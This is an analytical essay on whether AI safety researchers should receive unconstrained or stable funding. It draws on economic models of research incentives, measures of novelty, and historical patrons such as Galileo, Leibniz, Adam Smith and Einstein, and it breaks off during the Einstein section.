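# Funding researchers without constraints: patronage, independence and stable support for AI safety research

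## What unconstrained funding is and what is claimed for it

Unconstrained funding is money given for research or creative work without requiring the recipient to promise results. Recipients choose which problems to work on and may drop them for others. A few foundations and rich individuals give money on these terms, hoping for ideas that no plan would have produced. Academic scientists rely mostly on project grants, in which the funder pays for a described piece of work over a fixed term, usually one to five years, and judges the results before renewing.

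Suppose a scientist wins a three-year project grant. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) puts the median grant at large US universities at $300,000 over three years. The scientist's application sets out the work in stages, each ending in a milestone. If the terms resemble those of ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Agreement* (2024), the standard contract of a British government research agency, the scientist may spend the money only on the planned activities and needs written permission to change them. The agency can also ask for changes, which the scientist may not unreasonably refuse. Under a later version of the agreement, ARIA reviews the grant every quarter. The example agreement from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides for monthly reviews and monthly performance reports.

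A MacArthur Fellowship would pay the same scientist $800,000 in quarterly instalments over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows* page. Fellows may continue their current work or move into an entirely new field. The foundation does not ask fellows how they spent the money, though it has heard of some spending it on childcare and retirement savings. It also does not evaluate fellows' creativity during the term.

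### Five dials

Many arrangements lie between these two, because a funder can tighten or loosen several terms independently. The five that matter most are who picks the problem, how long the money lasts, what the recipient must report, what happens to the recipient if the work fails, and whether the recipient may change direction. Funding counts as unconstrained when the recipient controls the problem and the direction and has promised no results. It can still be short-term or require a yearly report.

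The consequences of failure are easy to overlook. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding American biologists. The standard project grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, typically lasted three to five years, and the money stopped if the agency did not renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, usually appointed its investigators for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time, and kept paying for two years after a termination so that nobody had to close a laboratory abruptly.

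The table places six common kinds of support on the dials. Each row describes a typical case, and exceptions are easy to find.

| Kind of support | Who picks the problem | How long it lasts | Reporting | Cost of failure | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patronage | Recipient, or patron by commission | As long as the goodwill | Informal | Patron may lose interest | Depends on the patron |
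| Tenure | Professor | To retirement, for the salary | Light | Low for the salary, higher for outside grants | Free |
| No-strings fellowship | Fellow | Fixed term | None | None during the term | Free |
| Prize for past work | Winner | One payment | None | No prize | Free |
| Company salary | Employer | Until either side ends it | To a manager | Reassignment or dismissal | Employer decides |
| Project grant | Researcher proposes, funder approves | Usually one to five years | Regular | No renewal | With the funder's consent |

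Patronage is the hardest form of funding to classify. It is support of a thinker or artist by a rich person, court or institution, based more on trust in the person than on a plan of work. In the essay *Notes on Patronage*, Jenn, an organiser of community events, describes writing twice-yearly reports for an institutional fund and bets that two well-known bloggers with private patrons write none and probably just have dinner with the patron now and then. But such trust has never guaranteed the freedom to choose one's own work. Jenn also notes that Rembrandt and Michelangelo spent many working hours on whatever their patrons wanted.

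Project grants can give researchers more freedom to change direction than their terms suggest. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and the agency funded the grant with a strong recommendation to drop that project. Capecchi put almost all the effort into it anyway, and later shared a Nobel prize for the result. But he had no extra room to fail. By his own account, which Azoulay and colleagues retell, the NIH money would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong data by the renewal date.

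Freedom and stability are separate features of funding, though discussions often confuse them. Stable funding is money that a funder promises for several years, whether or not the researcher is free to choose the problem. Jenn had freedom without stability when a friend gave $10,000 to start some experimental events, with anonymity as the only condition. The Pew Scholarship for young biologists is a larger example. Its jury judges the person rather than a project, but at the time of the HHMI comparison it was a one-time award of only about $60,000 a year for four years, and scholars still had to find other grants to keep a laboratory going. An engineer with a permanent post in a company laboratory has stability without freedom, since the salary is steady but a manager picks the problem.

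Famous programmes tend to provide both freedom and long-term support, along with a lot of money. HHMI appoints investigators for seven years, renewable after review, and pays their salaries and research budgets. Harvard Medical School puts the total at roughly $11 million per investigator. If these scientists do better than their colleagues, the reason could be the freedom, the length of the appointment, the money, or HHMI's skill in selecting scientists.

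### Selection and treatment

That last possibility causes researchers the most trouble. A funder with any skill at finding exceptional people will end up with a list of exceptional careers, even if the money had nothing to do with them. The selection effect is the part of the difference that arises because the funder picked better people, and the treatment effect is the part that the funding caused.

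For any one person, write *y*₁ for what they would produce with the funding and *y*₀ for what they would produce without it. The treatment effect for that person is *y*₁ − *y*₀. Nobody can observe it directly, because each person either gets the funding or does not. What anyone can observe is the gap between the funded group and the unfunded group, and that gap splits into two parts:

observed gap = (average *y*₁ of the funded − average *y*₀ of the funded) + (average *y*₀ of the funded − average *y*₀ of the unfunded)

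The first bracket is the treatment effect on the people who got the money, and the second is the selection effect. Suppose fellows average six highly cited papers in a decade and other scientists average two. If the fellows would have written five without the fellowship, selection accounts for three papers of the four-paper gap and the fellowship for one. The five is hard to estimate because no record shows what the fellows would have written without the money. Researchers can estimate it with an experiment that gives out money at random, or with a quasi-experiment that uses similar people who happened to miss out. The quasi-experiment is reliable only to the extent that those people really are similar to the fellows.

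The apparent effect of funding also depends on what the researcher would do without it. A professor who loses one grant may have others. For an independent researcher, someone who works on grants or gifts without a post at a university, company or research organisation, the alternative may be a job outside research. In that case, almost any funding will look effective, whether or not it comes with conditions. Testing whether freedom helps requires comparing unconstrained funding with the same amount of money on tighter terms. Researchers also decide which grants to pursue, as Myers and Tham stress, so a funder who changes the terms will change who applies.

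### Measuring a breakthrough

All of this assumes that somebody can count breakthroughs, and the available counts are rough. The most common method uses citations. Azoulay and colleagues count how many of a scientist's papers are among the most cited 25%, 5% and 1% of papers from the same year, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. (By early 2008, a life-science paper from 1980 needed 98 citations to reach the top 5%, and one from 2000 needed 57.) This method can miss breakthroughs that readers are slow to recognize. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found no significant relationship between introducing a new topic to a field and citations over the following five years. A likely explanation is that some work is too novel for its first readers, which *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) proposes for papers that win recognition late.

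Other studies try to measure novelty itself, by looking for unusual combinations in a paper's reference list. One widely used score takes every pair of journals that the paper cites and asks how often other papers cite those two together, relative to what chance would predict:

commonness of journals *i* and *j* = (joint citations of *i* and *j* × all citation pairs) ÷ (pairs that include *i* × pairs that include *j*)

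The score is then the negative logarithm of the tenth percentile of commonness among the paper's pairs, so rarer combinations score higher. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compared this score with labels such as "new finding" that biologists had given to papers. A score one standard deviation higher went with 7.47% more of those tags, a modest link. A rival score, which rewards journal pairs that no earlier paper had cited together, matched the experts' judgements on only some of the tags. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) reports a closer match with peer judgement from a method that also uses the meaning of a paper's subject terms and their place in a hierarchy. A finding about "novel" research can therefore depend on which score the study used.

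Prizes avoid some of this, since the judges know the field and have had time to think, but they often come late. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, 2014) found that after 1985 about 60% of physics prizes, 52% of chemistry prizes and 49% of medicine prizes came more than 20 years after the discovery. A funder who backed a discovery made in 2026 could easily wait until the late 2040s for a prize of that kind to confirm the choice.

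### AI safety and alignment

AI safety research is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm that could follow if people lost control of them. It includes theoretical arguments about how advanced systems might come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, tests of what current systems can do, attempts to interpret their internal computations, and training methods meant to make them behave better. Its scope is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) include any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, such as work on bias and privacy, and object that many in the field reserve the name for work on catastrophes from future systems. Alignment is the part of AI safety research aimed at making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats it as a core part of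 the field, but not all of it.

Some researchers call alignment pre-paradigmatic, meaning that the field does not yet agree on its basic concepts, problems or standards of success. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a paradigm gains acceptance by solving problems that a field already considers pressing. The description has some merit. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the word "alignment" has several meanings, and that technical language hides disagreements about values between them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues that the goal is not well defined, because it presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values. But people use the label loosely, and a participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* remarks that most of those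 who use it do not seem to have read Kuhn. Disagreement over definitions is also weaker evidence for the label than it may seem, since researchers can disagree about what alignment is and still agree that a particular experiment taught them something.

### The case in five claims

The argument for funding AI safety researchers without constraints rests on five claims, and a person could easily accept some and reject others.

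1. Major ideas are often unplanned. If that is right, a funder who insists on a plan will tend to miss them. The NOMIS Foundation's *Enabling Fundamental Research* gives roughly this reason for backing questions whose answers nobody can predict, while granting that clear deliverables suit incremental progress in established fields.

2. Freedom and time make such ideas more likely. This is a claim about treatment effects, and really two claims, since freedom might help where extra years do not, or the other way round. An early version inspired the MacArthur Fellowships: in 1976 the physician George Burch argued that funders should leave creative investigators alone, without applications, review committees or pressure to publish. The biologist Bruce Alberts makes a related complaint on a page from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that the American system favours short-term research with practical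 uses.

3. Funders can pick the right people. The MacArthur Foundation receives about 2,000 nominations a year and usually chooses between 20 and 30 fellows, with a committee of about twelve. In AI safety the method is less settled. The author of *Alignment Fellowship* proposed paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they saw fit, and several commenters liked the idea but disliked the plan to choose the winners by vote. A funder with poor judgement might still do well by making many small bets, provided the second claim holds strongly enough.

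4. AI safety needs such ideas. Leo Gao reasons that because alignment is largely pre-paradigmatic, there is a high chance that substantial progress will require a paradigm shift. In the comments on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a report on hiring and funding in the field, a researcher named Tsvi complains that funders treat it as unimportant to "fund a smart motivated youngster without a plan for 3 years with little evaluation". Another commenter expects the most useful work to start from simple experiments with surprising results. That is also a belief in unplanned discovery, but it gives no reason to move money away from the experiments already under way.

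5. The ideas can arrive in time to matter. A three-year gift that starts at the end of 2026 runs to the end of 2029, and a new idea then needs further years of testing before anyone can build it into a working system. If AI systems capable of serious harm come sooner than that, or if AI systems take over most of the research themselves, an insight that would have been worth a great deal in 2032 may be worth very little.

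## Models of why freedom and time might produce more breakthroughs

### Why markets pay too little for basic research

The economics of research funding began with the question of why businesses, which pay for a great deal of research, would not pay for enough of it. Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, gave what became the standard answer in a 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. A firm funds research when it expects to collect more money than it spends, but basic research, which aims at understanding rather than at a product, often pays off in places where the firm does no business. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera, later found that a fresh culture did not kill them, and changed course to find out why. A company that had paid only to learn about chicken cholera would have collected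 very little of what the answer was worth. Nelson also concluded that loose goals are rational when work is this uncertain, because a researcher who can follow surprises gets more out of each dollar.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962), another RAND economist, gave three reasons for the shortfall. First, research is risky, and investors can spread only some of the risk. Second, its results are hard to own. If tests show that a metal resists heat, the discoverer would have to charge every user of the metal, as well as anyone who goes on to test related metals. Third, knowledge costs almost nothing to share, so any price that would pay for the research also keeps some people from using it. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge a piece of information until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Arrow expected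 the shortfall to be worst for basic research, and concluded that governments or other bodies not guided by profit and loss would have to fund research.

A government could accept this whole argument for subsidy and still pay for basic research through short contracts with monthly reviews. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, similarly object that the traditional case gives no clear reason to put the subsidised work in a university instead of a company. Arrow went a little further. He thought that individual talent mattered much more than the firm, and suggested research contracts with individuals. He also noted that early in a line of research nobody has strong grounds for preferring one approach, which favours starting many and dropping the weaker ones as results come in. But he warned that insuring inventors against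 failure "would surely very greatly weaken the incentives to succeed."

### Why paying for early results produces safe projects

A funder who worries about idleness will want to pay for results. Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, worked out how far that can sensibly go. In his model the result of a project is the worker's effort plus luck, and the funder sees only the result. The worker dislikes risk. The best contract pays a fixed salary plus a share of the result:

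share = 1 ÷ (1 + *r* × *k* × *σ*²)

Here *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *k* measures how quickly extra effort becomes costly, and *σ*² is the variance of the luck. The worker's pay should depend less on the result when luck has more influence over it. If *r* and *k* are both 1, for example, the worker's share should be one half when the variance is 1 and one tenth when it is 9.

Judging people early causes a separate problem. Holmström considers managers who choose between projects that pay off soon and projects that pay off late. Investors see the returns but not the choice. Managers who are less patient than investors will lean towards quick projects, because early returns make them look able. Investors know this and allow for it, but that doesn't help, because a manager who chose the slow project would then look worse than average. A scientist whose grant is up for renewal in three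 years seems to be in a similar position.

Holmström's remedy gives researchers only limited freedom, though. He thinks innovation needs exceptional tolerance of failure, but that this tolerance will lead to slack without closer monitoring. He also shows that the harder it is to measure someone's main task, the fewer other activities an employer should allow, since weak rewards for the main task cannot keep the person from a tempting side project. A funder following Holmström could offer scientists long contracts that tolerate failure but give them very little choice of what to work on.

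Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, added learning to the problem. In each of two periods, a worker can shirk, use a known method (exploitation) or try a new method whose chance of success is unknown (exploration). The funder sees only successes and failures. Manso finds that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, and sometimes even rewards it, while paying well for late success. It pays nothing for an early success on its own, because the known method is the easiest way to get one. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who does the reverse.

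### A worked example

Suppose a known method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 0.3 probability of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it is bad and succeeds 10% of the time. On a first attempt its chance of success is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

which is well below 0.5. A researcher with one period to work should leave it alone.

With more periods, the first attempt also provides information. After a success, Bayes' rule gives

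probability that the method is good = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.79

chance that it succeeds again ≈ 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1 ≈ 0.74

After a failure, the probability that the method is good falls to 0.03 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.05, and the chance of success next time is only 0.14. So the researcher continues after a success and goes back to the known method after a failure. Over two periods the expected number of successes is

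0.34 + 0.34 × 0.735 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.92

The known method would give 1.00. Longer horizons change the ranking.

| Periods | New method first | Known method throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 2.00 |

(The figures for three and four periods assume that the researcher also goes back to the known method if the second attempt fails. One success and one failure leave the probability that the method is good at 0.3, where it started, and with two periods or fewer to go that is too low.)

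The gain from exploring is tiny at three periods and about 5% at four. More time makes exploration worthwhile in this model only because researchers have longer to use what they learned from the first attempt, so short AI timelines are one reason against exploratory work. Manso points out that sharing results has a similar effect. If three researchers have only two periods, and one tries the new method while the other two wait to see whether it works, the group can expect 3.08 successes, compared with 3.00 if all three play safe. A single researcher with two periods would expect fewer successes by exploring. As in Arrow's problem, most of the benefit goes to people other than the one who took the risk.

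Suppose the funder renews grants only after a success in the first period, and losing the grant ends the work. The explorer then has a 34% chance of renewal and can expect about 1.12 successes over four periods. The cautious researcher has a 50% chance and can expect 1.25. Without the renewal rule, the new method is the better choice over four periods.

Rewarding only sustained success would not fix it, because two successes in a row have a 25% chance with either method and so don't help the funder tell which one the researcher used. An early failure is some evidence of the new method, since its chance is 66% with that method and 50% with the known one. Manso calls exploration of this kind radical, and shows that if it also takes the researcher enough extra effort, the funder does best to pay something for early failure. Paying for failure encourages shirking, so the contract also needs a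 large reward for later success.

A series of short contracts cannot motivate exploration. If each contract stands alone, rewarding first-period success pushes the researcher towards the known method, and rewarding first-period failure pushes them towards doing nothing. The funder has to promise at the start to pay later, and keep the promise. But short contracts work as well as long ones for motivating exploitation.

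Manso's model supports stable funding more than unconstrained funding. In it, the funder chooses the method it wants the researcher to use and designs the pay to encourage that choice. The funder must also give prompt feedback, because a researcher who never learns that the new method failed cannot switch back to the old one. A fellowship without conditions lacks the model's reward for late success, unless the researcher's later career provides it. Manso and Florian Ederer found the predicted pattern in a laboratory experiment, but a laboratory task has the same simple structure as the model.

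The example assumes that everyone knows the new method has a 30% chance of being good, but in real research the odds are often unknown. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, admits that he and Arrow had not fully seen this difficulty when they wrote their early papers. Researchers frequently fail to imagine the path their work ends up taking, and nobody can put a probability on a path they have not imagined. Nelson came to think of technology as evolving, with many attempts competing and the winners and losers sorted out afterwards. That is a good reason to want variety, but it does not settle how many years a funder should pay for.

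### Who should choose the problem

Aghion and colleagues model freedom directly. A product has to pass through a chain of stages. At each stage, scientists can follow a practical strategy, which may move the project forward, or an alternative one that they might enjoy more. They find out which they prefer only after they see the problem, and with probability *α* they prefer the practical strategy.

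A university promises to let them choose and pays a wage of *R*. A firm will make them follow the practical strategy whatever they prefer, so it has to pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*, where *z* is the price of doing work one likes less. If the practical strategy succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth *V*, then hiring one scientist yields

firm: *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

university: *αpV* − *R*

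The firm does better whenever *pV* is greater than *z*. At the last stage, *V* is the value of the finished product, so the firm loses a lot of money if scientists work on something else. At earlier stages, *V* is only the value of reaching the next stage. The paper gives the example of a drug worth $10 billion that must pass ten stages. If a drug that passes the first stage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the other nine, passing the first stage is worth about $10 million, and the difference between paying a scientist $200,000 a year and $100,000 starts to matter. Scientists should therefore control their own agendas in the early stages, and managers should take over later.

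For an estimate of how much less scientists are paid when they have research freedom, Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Scott Stern, who compared competing job offers to new biology PhDs and found salary differences of roughly 20–30%. Aghion and colleagues suspect that the true gap is larger, because the comparison leaves out scientists who would never consider a company job.

In an eight-stage version of the model, the best policy keeps the first three stages in universities and gives the project a 7.8% chance of reaching the end. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because only about two scientists are worth hiring for the second stage. But the academic wage in this example is zero, so the university can hire without limit, which exaggerates the difference.

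In this model, freedom helps because free scientists cost less, so a funder can employ more of them. Each is less likely to advance the project than a scientist who takes orders, so the model does not show that freedom itself produces breakthroughs. An extension comes closer to supporting that claim. In it, the alternative strategy sometimes opens a completely new line of research, which a firm might ignore in favour of something nearer to market. But the extension assumes that free scientists sometimes find such lines and does not explain why they would.

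In the model, a promise of freedom has to be believable. A firm that promised its scientists they could choose their own work would break the promise as soon as they chose badly. Aghion and colleagues suspect that universities can keep the promise because administrators at non-profits gain little from directing researchers. A funder's promise of freedom is also weak if the funder can withdraw the money at any quarterly review.

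An older argument for scientific freedom comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who spent years opposing J. D. Bernal's view that society should plan research around human needs. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal, a crystallographer, argued that British science was short of money and badly organised, with laboratories duplicating work and neglecting problems that mattered to ordinary people. He wanted plans flexible enough to change as discoveries came in. Polanyi's best-known reply is the 1962 essay *The Republic of Science*.

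Polanyi compares science to a group assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. Giving each helper a share of the pieces to work on alone would achieve little, since a piece may fit with someone else's. A central director would slow everyone down to the speed of one person. The helpers do best when they work in sight of each other and each looks for the next step that the latest piece has made possible. Scientists do the same through publication, and Polanyi thought that no planner could know enough to improve on it. He also recalled a radio programme in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb, on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could name a practical use for relativity.

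Polanyi's jigsaw analogy is a good argument against a ministry that wants to run science. It is a much weaker argument against an official who wants to intervene only slightly, as the blog post *Why Academic Freedom?* (Organizations and Markets, 2010) complains. Polanyi also wanted scientists to be free of planners but subject to their peers, who would judge whether work was plausible, valuable and original, and whose opinion would guide funding. A scientist with a private patron and no interest in peer opinion would fit badly into this system. The analogy also assumes that scientists can tell when their results fit together, which is harder in a field without agreed standards of success.

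### Searching without a goal

*Abandoning Objectives* (2011), by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, is the most quoted demonstration that aiming at a goal can make it harder to reach. They bred small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Each round, the computer scored the networks and made altered copies of the higher-scoring ones. In one condition, the score depended on how close the robot finished to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, it depended on how far the robot finished from where other robots had ended up, and the exit did not count.

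In a maze of medium difficulty, novelty search and goal-seeking both succeeded in all 40 runs, but goal-seeking needed about three times as many trials. In a harder maze, with dead ends that led robots close to the exit and then blocked them, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, goal-seeking in 3, and choosing networks at random in 4. Using distance to the exit as a guide was no better than choosing at random because the route out began by leading away from the exit. Stanley and Lehman later argued in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that ambitious objectives mislead science funders in the same way.

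However, a maze is weak evidence about science. It is small and walled, so a search that keeps visiting new places eventually runs out of dead ends. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep finding new locations forever by wandering into open space, and novelty search lost nearly all of its advantage. They had also decided in advance that novelty meant finishing in a new location, which is a very good definition for a maze. Nobody has an equally good one for research. The computer could run tens of thousands of attempts and recognise the exit at once, whereas a funder may pay for a few dozen careers and wait decades to learn which ones succeeded. The experiment shows that rewarding visible progress can backfire badly when the path is deceptive, but not how often scientific problems are like that.

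### Idleness and crowding

Tolerating failure protects people who are not trying. Adam Smith made this point about endowed professors in 1776, and the later models support it. An idle researcher and an unlucky explorer look alike to a funder who sees only results, and in Manso's model the idle one fails even more often. Threatening to stop the money therefore helps when a researcher is mainly tempted to do nothing, but hurts when the main temptation is to play safe. Supporters of unconstrained funding in effect assume that they can find researchers of the second kind, so their case depends on good selection more than it may appear to.

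Free researchers may also concentrate on the same few problems. Aghion and colleagues assume that all the scientists at a given stage like the same strategy. They make this assumption partly for convenience and partly because most people find some research more fun. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community usually does best to spread its members over several approaches, including some that look less likely to work. But if every scientist independently picks the approach with the best prospects, they will all pick the same one.

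A small calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose six researchers can work on approach A or approach B, and *n* researchers on an approach succeed with probability

A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

If all six choose A, there is a 59% chance that somebody succeeds. If four choose A and two choose B, and the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance rises to 66%, the highest for any split.

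Kitcher argued that vanity can help by spreading researchers across approaches. Suppose the researchers on a successful approach share the credit equally. When all six are on A, each expects about 0.10 of a prize, and anyone who moves to B alone can expect 0.15. One of them moves and nobody else gains by following, so the group settles with five on A and one on B, which gives a 64% chance of success. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended on similar grounds the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, since society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing.

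This makes the effect of unconstrained funding on crowding hard to predict. Steady money lets someone spend years on an approach that everyone else has given up on. But it also weakens the incentive to seek credit, which moved the sixth researcher to B, and people who choose purely by interest may find the same things interesting. The effect also depends on feedback from data. In *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature*, the astrophysicist Loeb (2012) suggests that funders put perhaps 20% of their money into research without set goals, a figure that does not come from a model. He insists that such research stay close to data, because long periods without data allow "speculative theory bubbles" to grow.

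A funder could deal with crowding by paying researchers to work on neglected approaches. The funder would then have to know which approaches are neglected and which of those deserve another researcher, and would be choosing the researchers' problems for them.

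## Historical patrons and institutions that asked little in return

Rich people and institutions paid thinkers without asking for a plan of work long before economists modeled the arrangement. The patrons in the seven cases below asked for little in return, though their requests ranged from nothing to a complete history of the patron's family.

| Case | Who paid, how much and for how long | Owed in return | Done beforehand | What followed |
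|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo, from 1610 | The Medici, through the University of Pisa: 1,000 scudi a year for life | Service at court, no teaching | Discoveries with the telescope, much of the work on motion | Books on floating bodies, sunspots and the Earth's motion, then a trial |
| Leibniz, from 1685 | The House of Brunswick: a salary for life | A history of the family | Calculus | Much philosophy and mathematics, and an unfinished history |
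| Adam Smith, from 1766 | The Duke of Buccleuch: £300 a year for life | Nothing more, after two years as tutor | *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* | *The Wealth of Nations* |
| Einstein, from 1914 | The Prussian Academy and a banker: 12,900 marks a year | Membership of the Academy, no teaching | Special relativity, a draft theory of gravity | General relativity |
| Institute for Advanced Study, from 1930 | Louis Bamberger and Caroline Fuld: a $5 million endowment | Nothing | Most of the first professors were already famous | A centre for mathematics and physics |
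| Laboratory of Molecular Biology, from 1947 | The Medical Research Council: a continuing budget | Research in a broad field | Ten years of work on haemoglobin without a structure | Protein structures, DNA sequencing |
| Venture Research, 1980–1990 | BP: £20–30 million, in three-year terms | No reports and no practical results | Varied | 14 major discoveries, by the organiser's own count |

### Galileo and Leibniz at court

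Galileo was teaching mathematics at Padua in 1610 when he discovered four moons of Jupiter. He dedicated them to Cosimo II de' Medici, the Grand Duke of Tuscany (Kollerstrom, 2004, *How Galileo Dedicated the Moons of Jupiter to Cosimo II de Medici*), and within months became the Grand Duke's philosopher and mathematician, with no duty to teach. Segre (2017), in *Galileo and the Medici*, points out that the University of Pisa paid his salary, grudgingly, so it is debatable whether the Medici were really his patrons. Cosimo put no restrictions on his work. Segre considers this an exception, because earlier Medici dukes had kept their artists and scholars under strict control.

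Historians disagree about how the court affected Galileo's science. Biagioli argues in *Galileo, Courtier* (1993) that courtly life shaped which questions Galileo studied, how he studied them and even what he concluded. Galileo no longer had to lecture, but if Biagioli is right, he still had to entertain an audience as a courtier. His 1612 book on floating bodies, for instance, came out of a dispute that he carried on partly at the Grand Duke's table.

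Segre doubts that patronage mattered so much. Galileo had made most of his scientific contributions before he left Padua, and Segre regards the famous *Dialogue* of 1632 as a brilliant popular account of earlier ideas. The dates support this view, since Galileo's last great book, on motion, drew heavily on experiments from the Padua years, when he had students to teach and lodgers to look after. The court post probably helped him more by giving him time to write than by leading him to new ideas.

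When Galileo left Venice's employment, he also lost a protector. In 1616 the Catholic Church forbade him to teach that the Earth moves around the Sun, and in 1633 the Inquisition sentenced him to life imprisonment, which he served mostly at home. The Grand Duke of Tuscany at the time could offer him only a carriage to Rome and the services of the Tuscan embassy. Segre suspects that none of this might have happened if Galileo had remained a well-paid employee of Venice, which was stronger than Tuscany and more independent of Rome.

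Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made a worse bargain. He had already invented calculus in Paris when he moved to Hanover in 1676 to serve the House of Brunswick as a councillor and librarian. In 1685 Duke Ernst August gave him a salary for life, a secretary, travel money and release from routine office work. In exchange, Leibniz would write a history of the dynasty, which wanted evidence of distinguished ancestors. He spent almost three years visiting archives in Germany, Austria and Italy, proved that the family was related to the Italian house of Este, and decided that the history needed an introduction about the formation of the Earth.

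After three decades of work on the history, Leibniz had reached the year 1005. When he stayed too long in Vienna, his employer suspended his salary. In 1714 the head of the family that employed him became King George I of Great Britain and moved the court to London, but told Leibniz to stay in Hanover and finish the book. Leibniz died there two years later, and an editor published the history in the 1840s.

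Leibniz still wrote a great deal of philosophy and mathematics during those years, but the obligation took a large share of his time. It kept growing because nobody had agreed how long the book should be, which was partly Leibniz's fault.

Michael Faraday escaped from a similar duty. According to *Curiosity-driven 'Blue Sky' Research* (Cadogan, 2014), a committee of the Royal Society and the Board of Longitude had Faraday working on glass for better naval telescopes. In 1830, after two of its leading members had died, he asked to put the glass aside for a while and work out his own thoughts. The committee later dissolved, and in 1831 he discovered electromagnetic induction. Leaving the glass work may have helped, though he had been experimenting with electricity and magnetism for ten years by then and might have made the discovery anyway.

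### Adam Smith's pension and Oxford's professors

Adam Smith's pension is the clearest of the individual cases. Smith, who had published *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1759, gave up his chair at Glasgow in 1764 to take the young Duke of Buccleuch around Europe until 1766. According to the website of Panmure House, Smith's last home in Edinburgh, he met Voltaire and spent a long period in Paris discussing economics. The Duke then paid him £300 a year for life, at least as much as he had earned from the chair. Smith went home to Kirkcaldy and spent most of the next ten years writing *The Wealth of Nations*.

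Smith had some of the main ideas before those ten years. He had lectured at Glasgow on prices and the division of labour, and he started writing a book in Toulouse because he was bored. Still, the money probably changed the result by giving him time, since it is hard to see how he could have written a work of that size and detail while teaching full-time.

Adam Smith attacked people who lived in a rather similar way in *The Wealth of Nations*. He had been a student at Oxford in the 1740s. Oxford's teachers drew their income from college endowments, while teachers at Glasgow, where he later taught, relied on students' fees, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Adam Smith at Oxford*. In *Book V*, Smith wrote that most of Oxford's public professors had for many years "given up altogether even the pretence of teaching."

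Smith argued that a professor who earns the same whether or not the students learn anything has no reason to do a tiresome job well. He thought supervision by other teachers also fails, because each will overlook a colleague's neglect in return for the same favour. A naturally energetic professor will still work hard, he added, but at something that brings a personal advantage.

That last remark helps explain why Smith could criticise endowments and still accept a pension. Oxford paid its professors to teach and did not check whether they did. The Duke's pension carried no duties that Smith could neglect, and he stood to gain from finishing a book that would add to his reputation. His theory therefore implies that money without conditions will work for an ambitious author and be wasted on someone with nothing in particular to do. The Duke had an unusually good basis for choosing Smith because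 he had spent two years with him, far more contact than a grant committee has with an applicant.

In 1778 Smith became a commissioner of customs at £600 a year, partly through the Duke's influence. He offered to give up the pension, but the Duke refused. Smith later regretted how much the office interrupted his writing. He revised his two books but never finished the other large works he had planned.

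### Einstein in Berlin

Berlin's physicists already knew Albert Einstein's work well when Max Planck and Walther Nernst visited him in Zurich in July 1913. They offered him membership of the Prussian Academy of Sciences and a professorship without teaching obligations, and probably also discussed a new physics institute for him to direct. The Einstein Papers' *Chronology, 1913* records votes in his favour of 21 to 1 among the Academy's mathematicians and scientists and 44 to 2 in the full Academy.

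Leopold Koppel, a banker, promised 6,000 marks a year for twelve years to cover half of Einstein's main salary of 12,000 marks, according to notes on the nomination in the Einstein Papers. The Einstein Papers' *Calendar 1914* records that the Academy added the usual member's salary of 900 marks. Einstein told friends that the Berliners were betting on him like a prize hen, and that he was not sure he could lay another egg.

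Einstein arrived in the spring of 1914 and published the general theory of relativity late in 1915, after what the Bibliotheca Alexandrina biography describes as a number of false starts. The post relieved him of a substantial teaching load. In his last winter in Zurich, he had taught courses on electricity and magnetism and on optics, run a seminar and supervised exercises.

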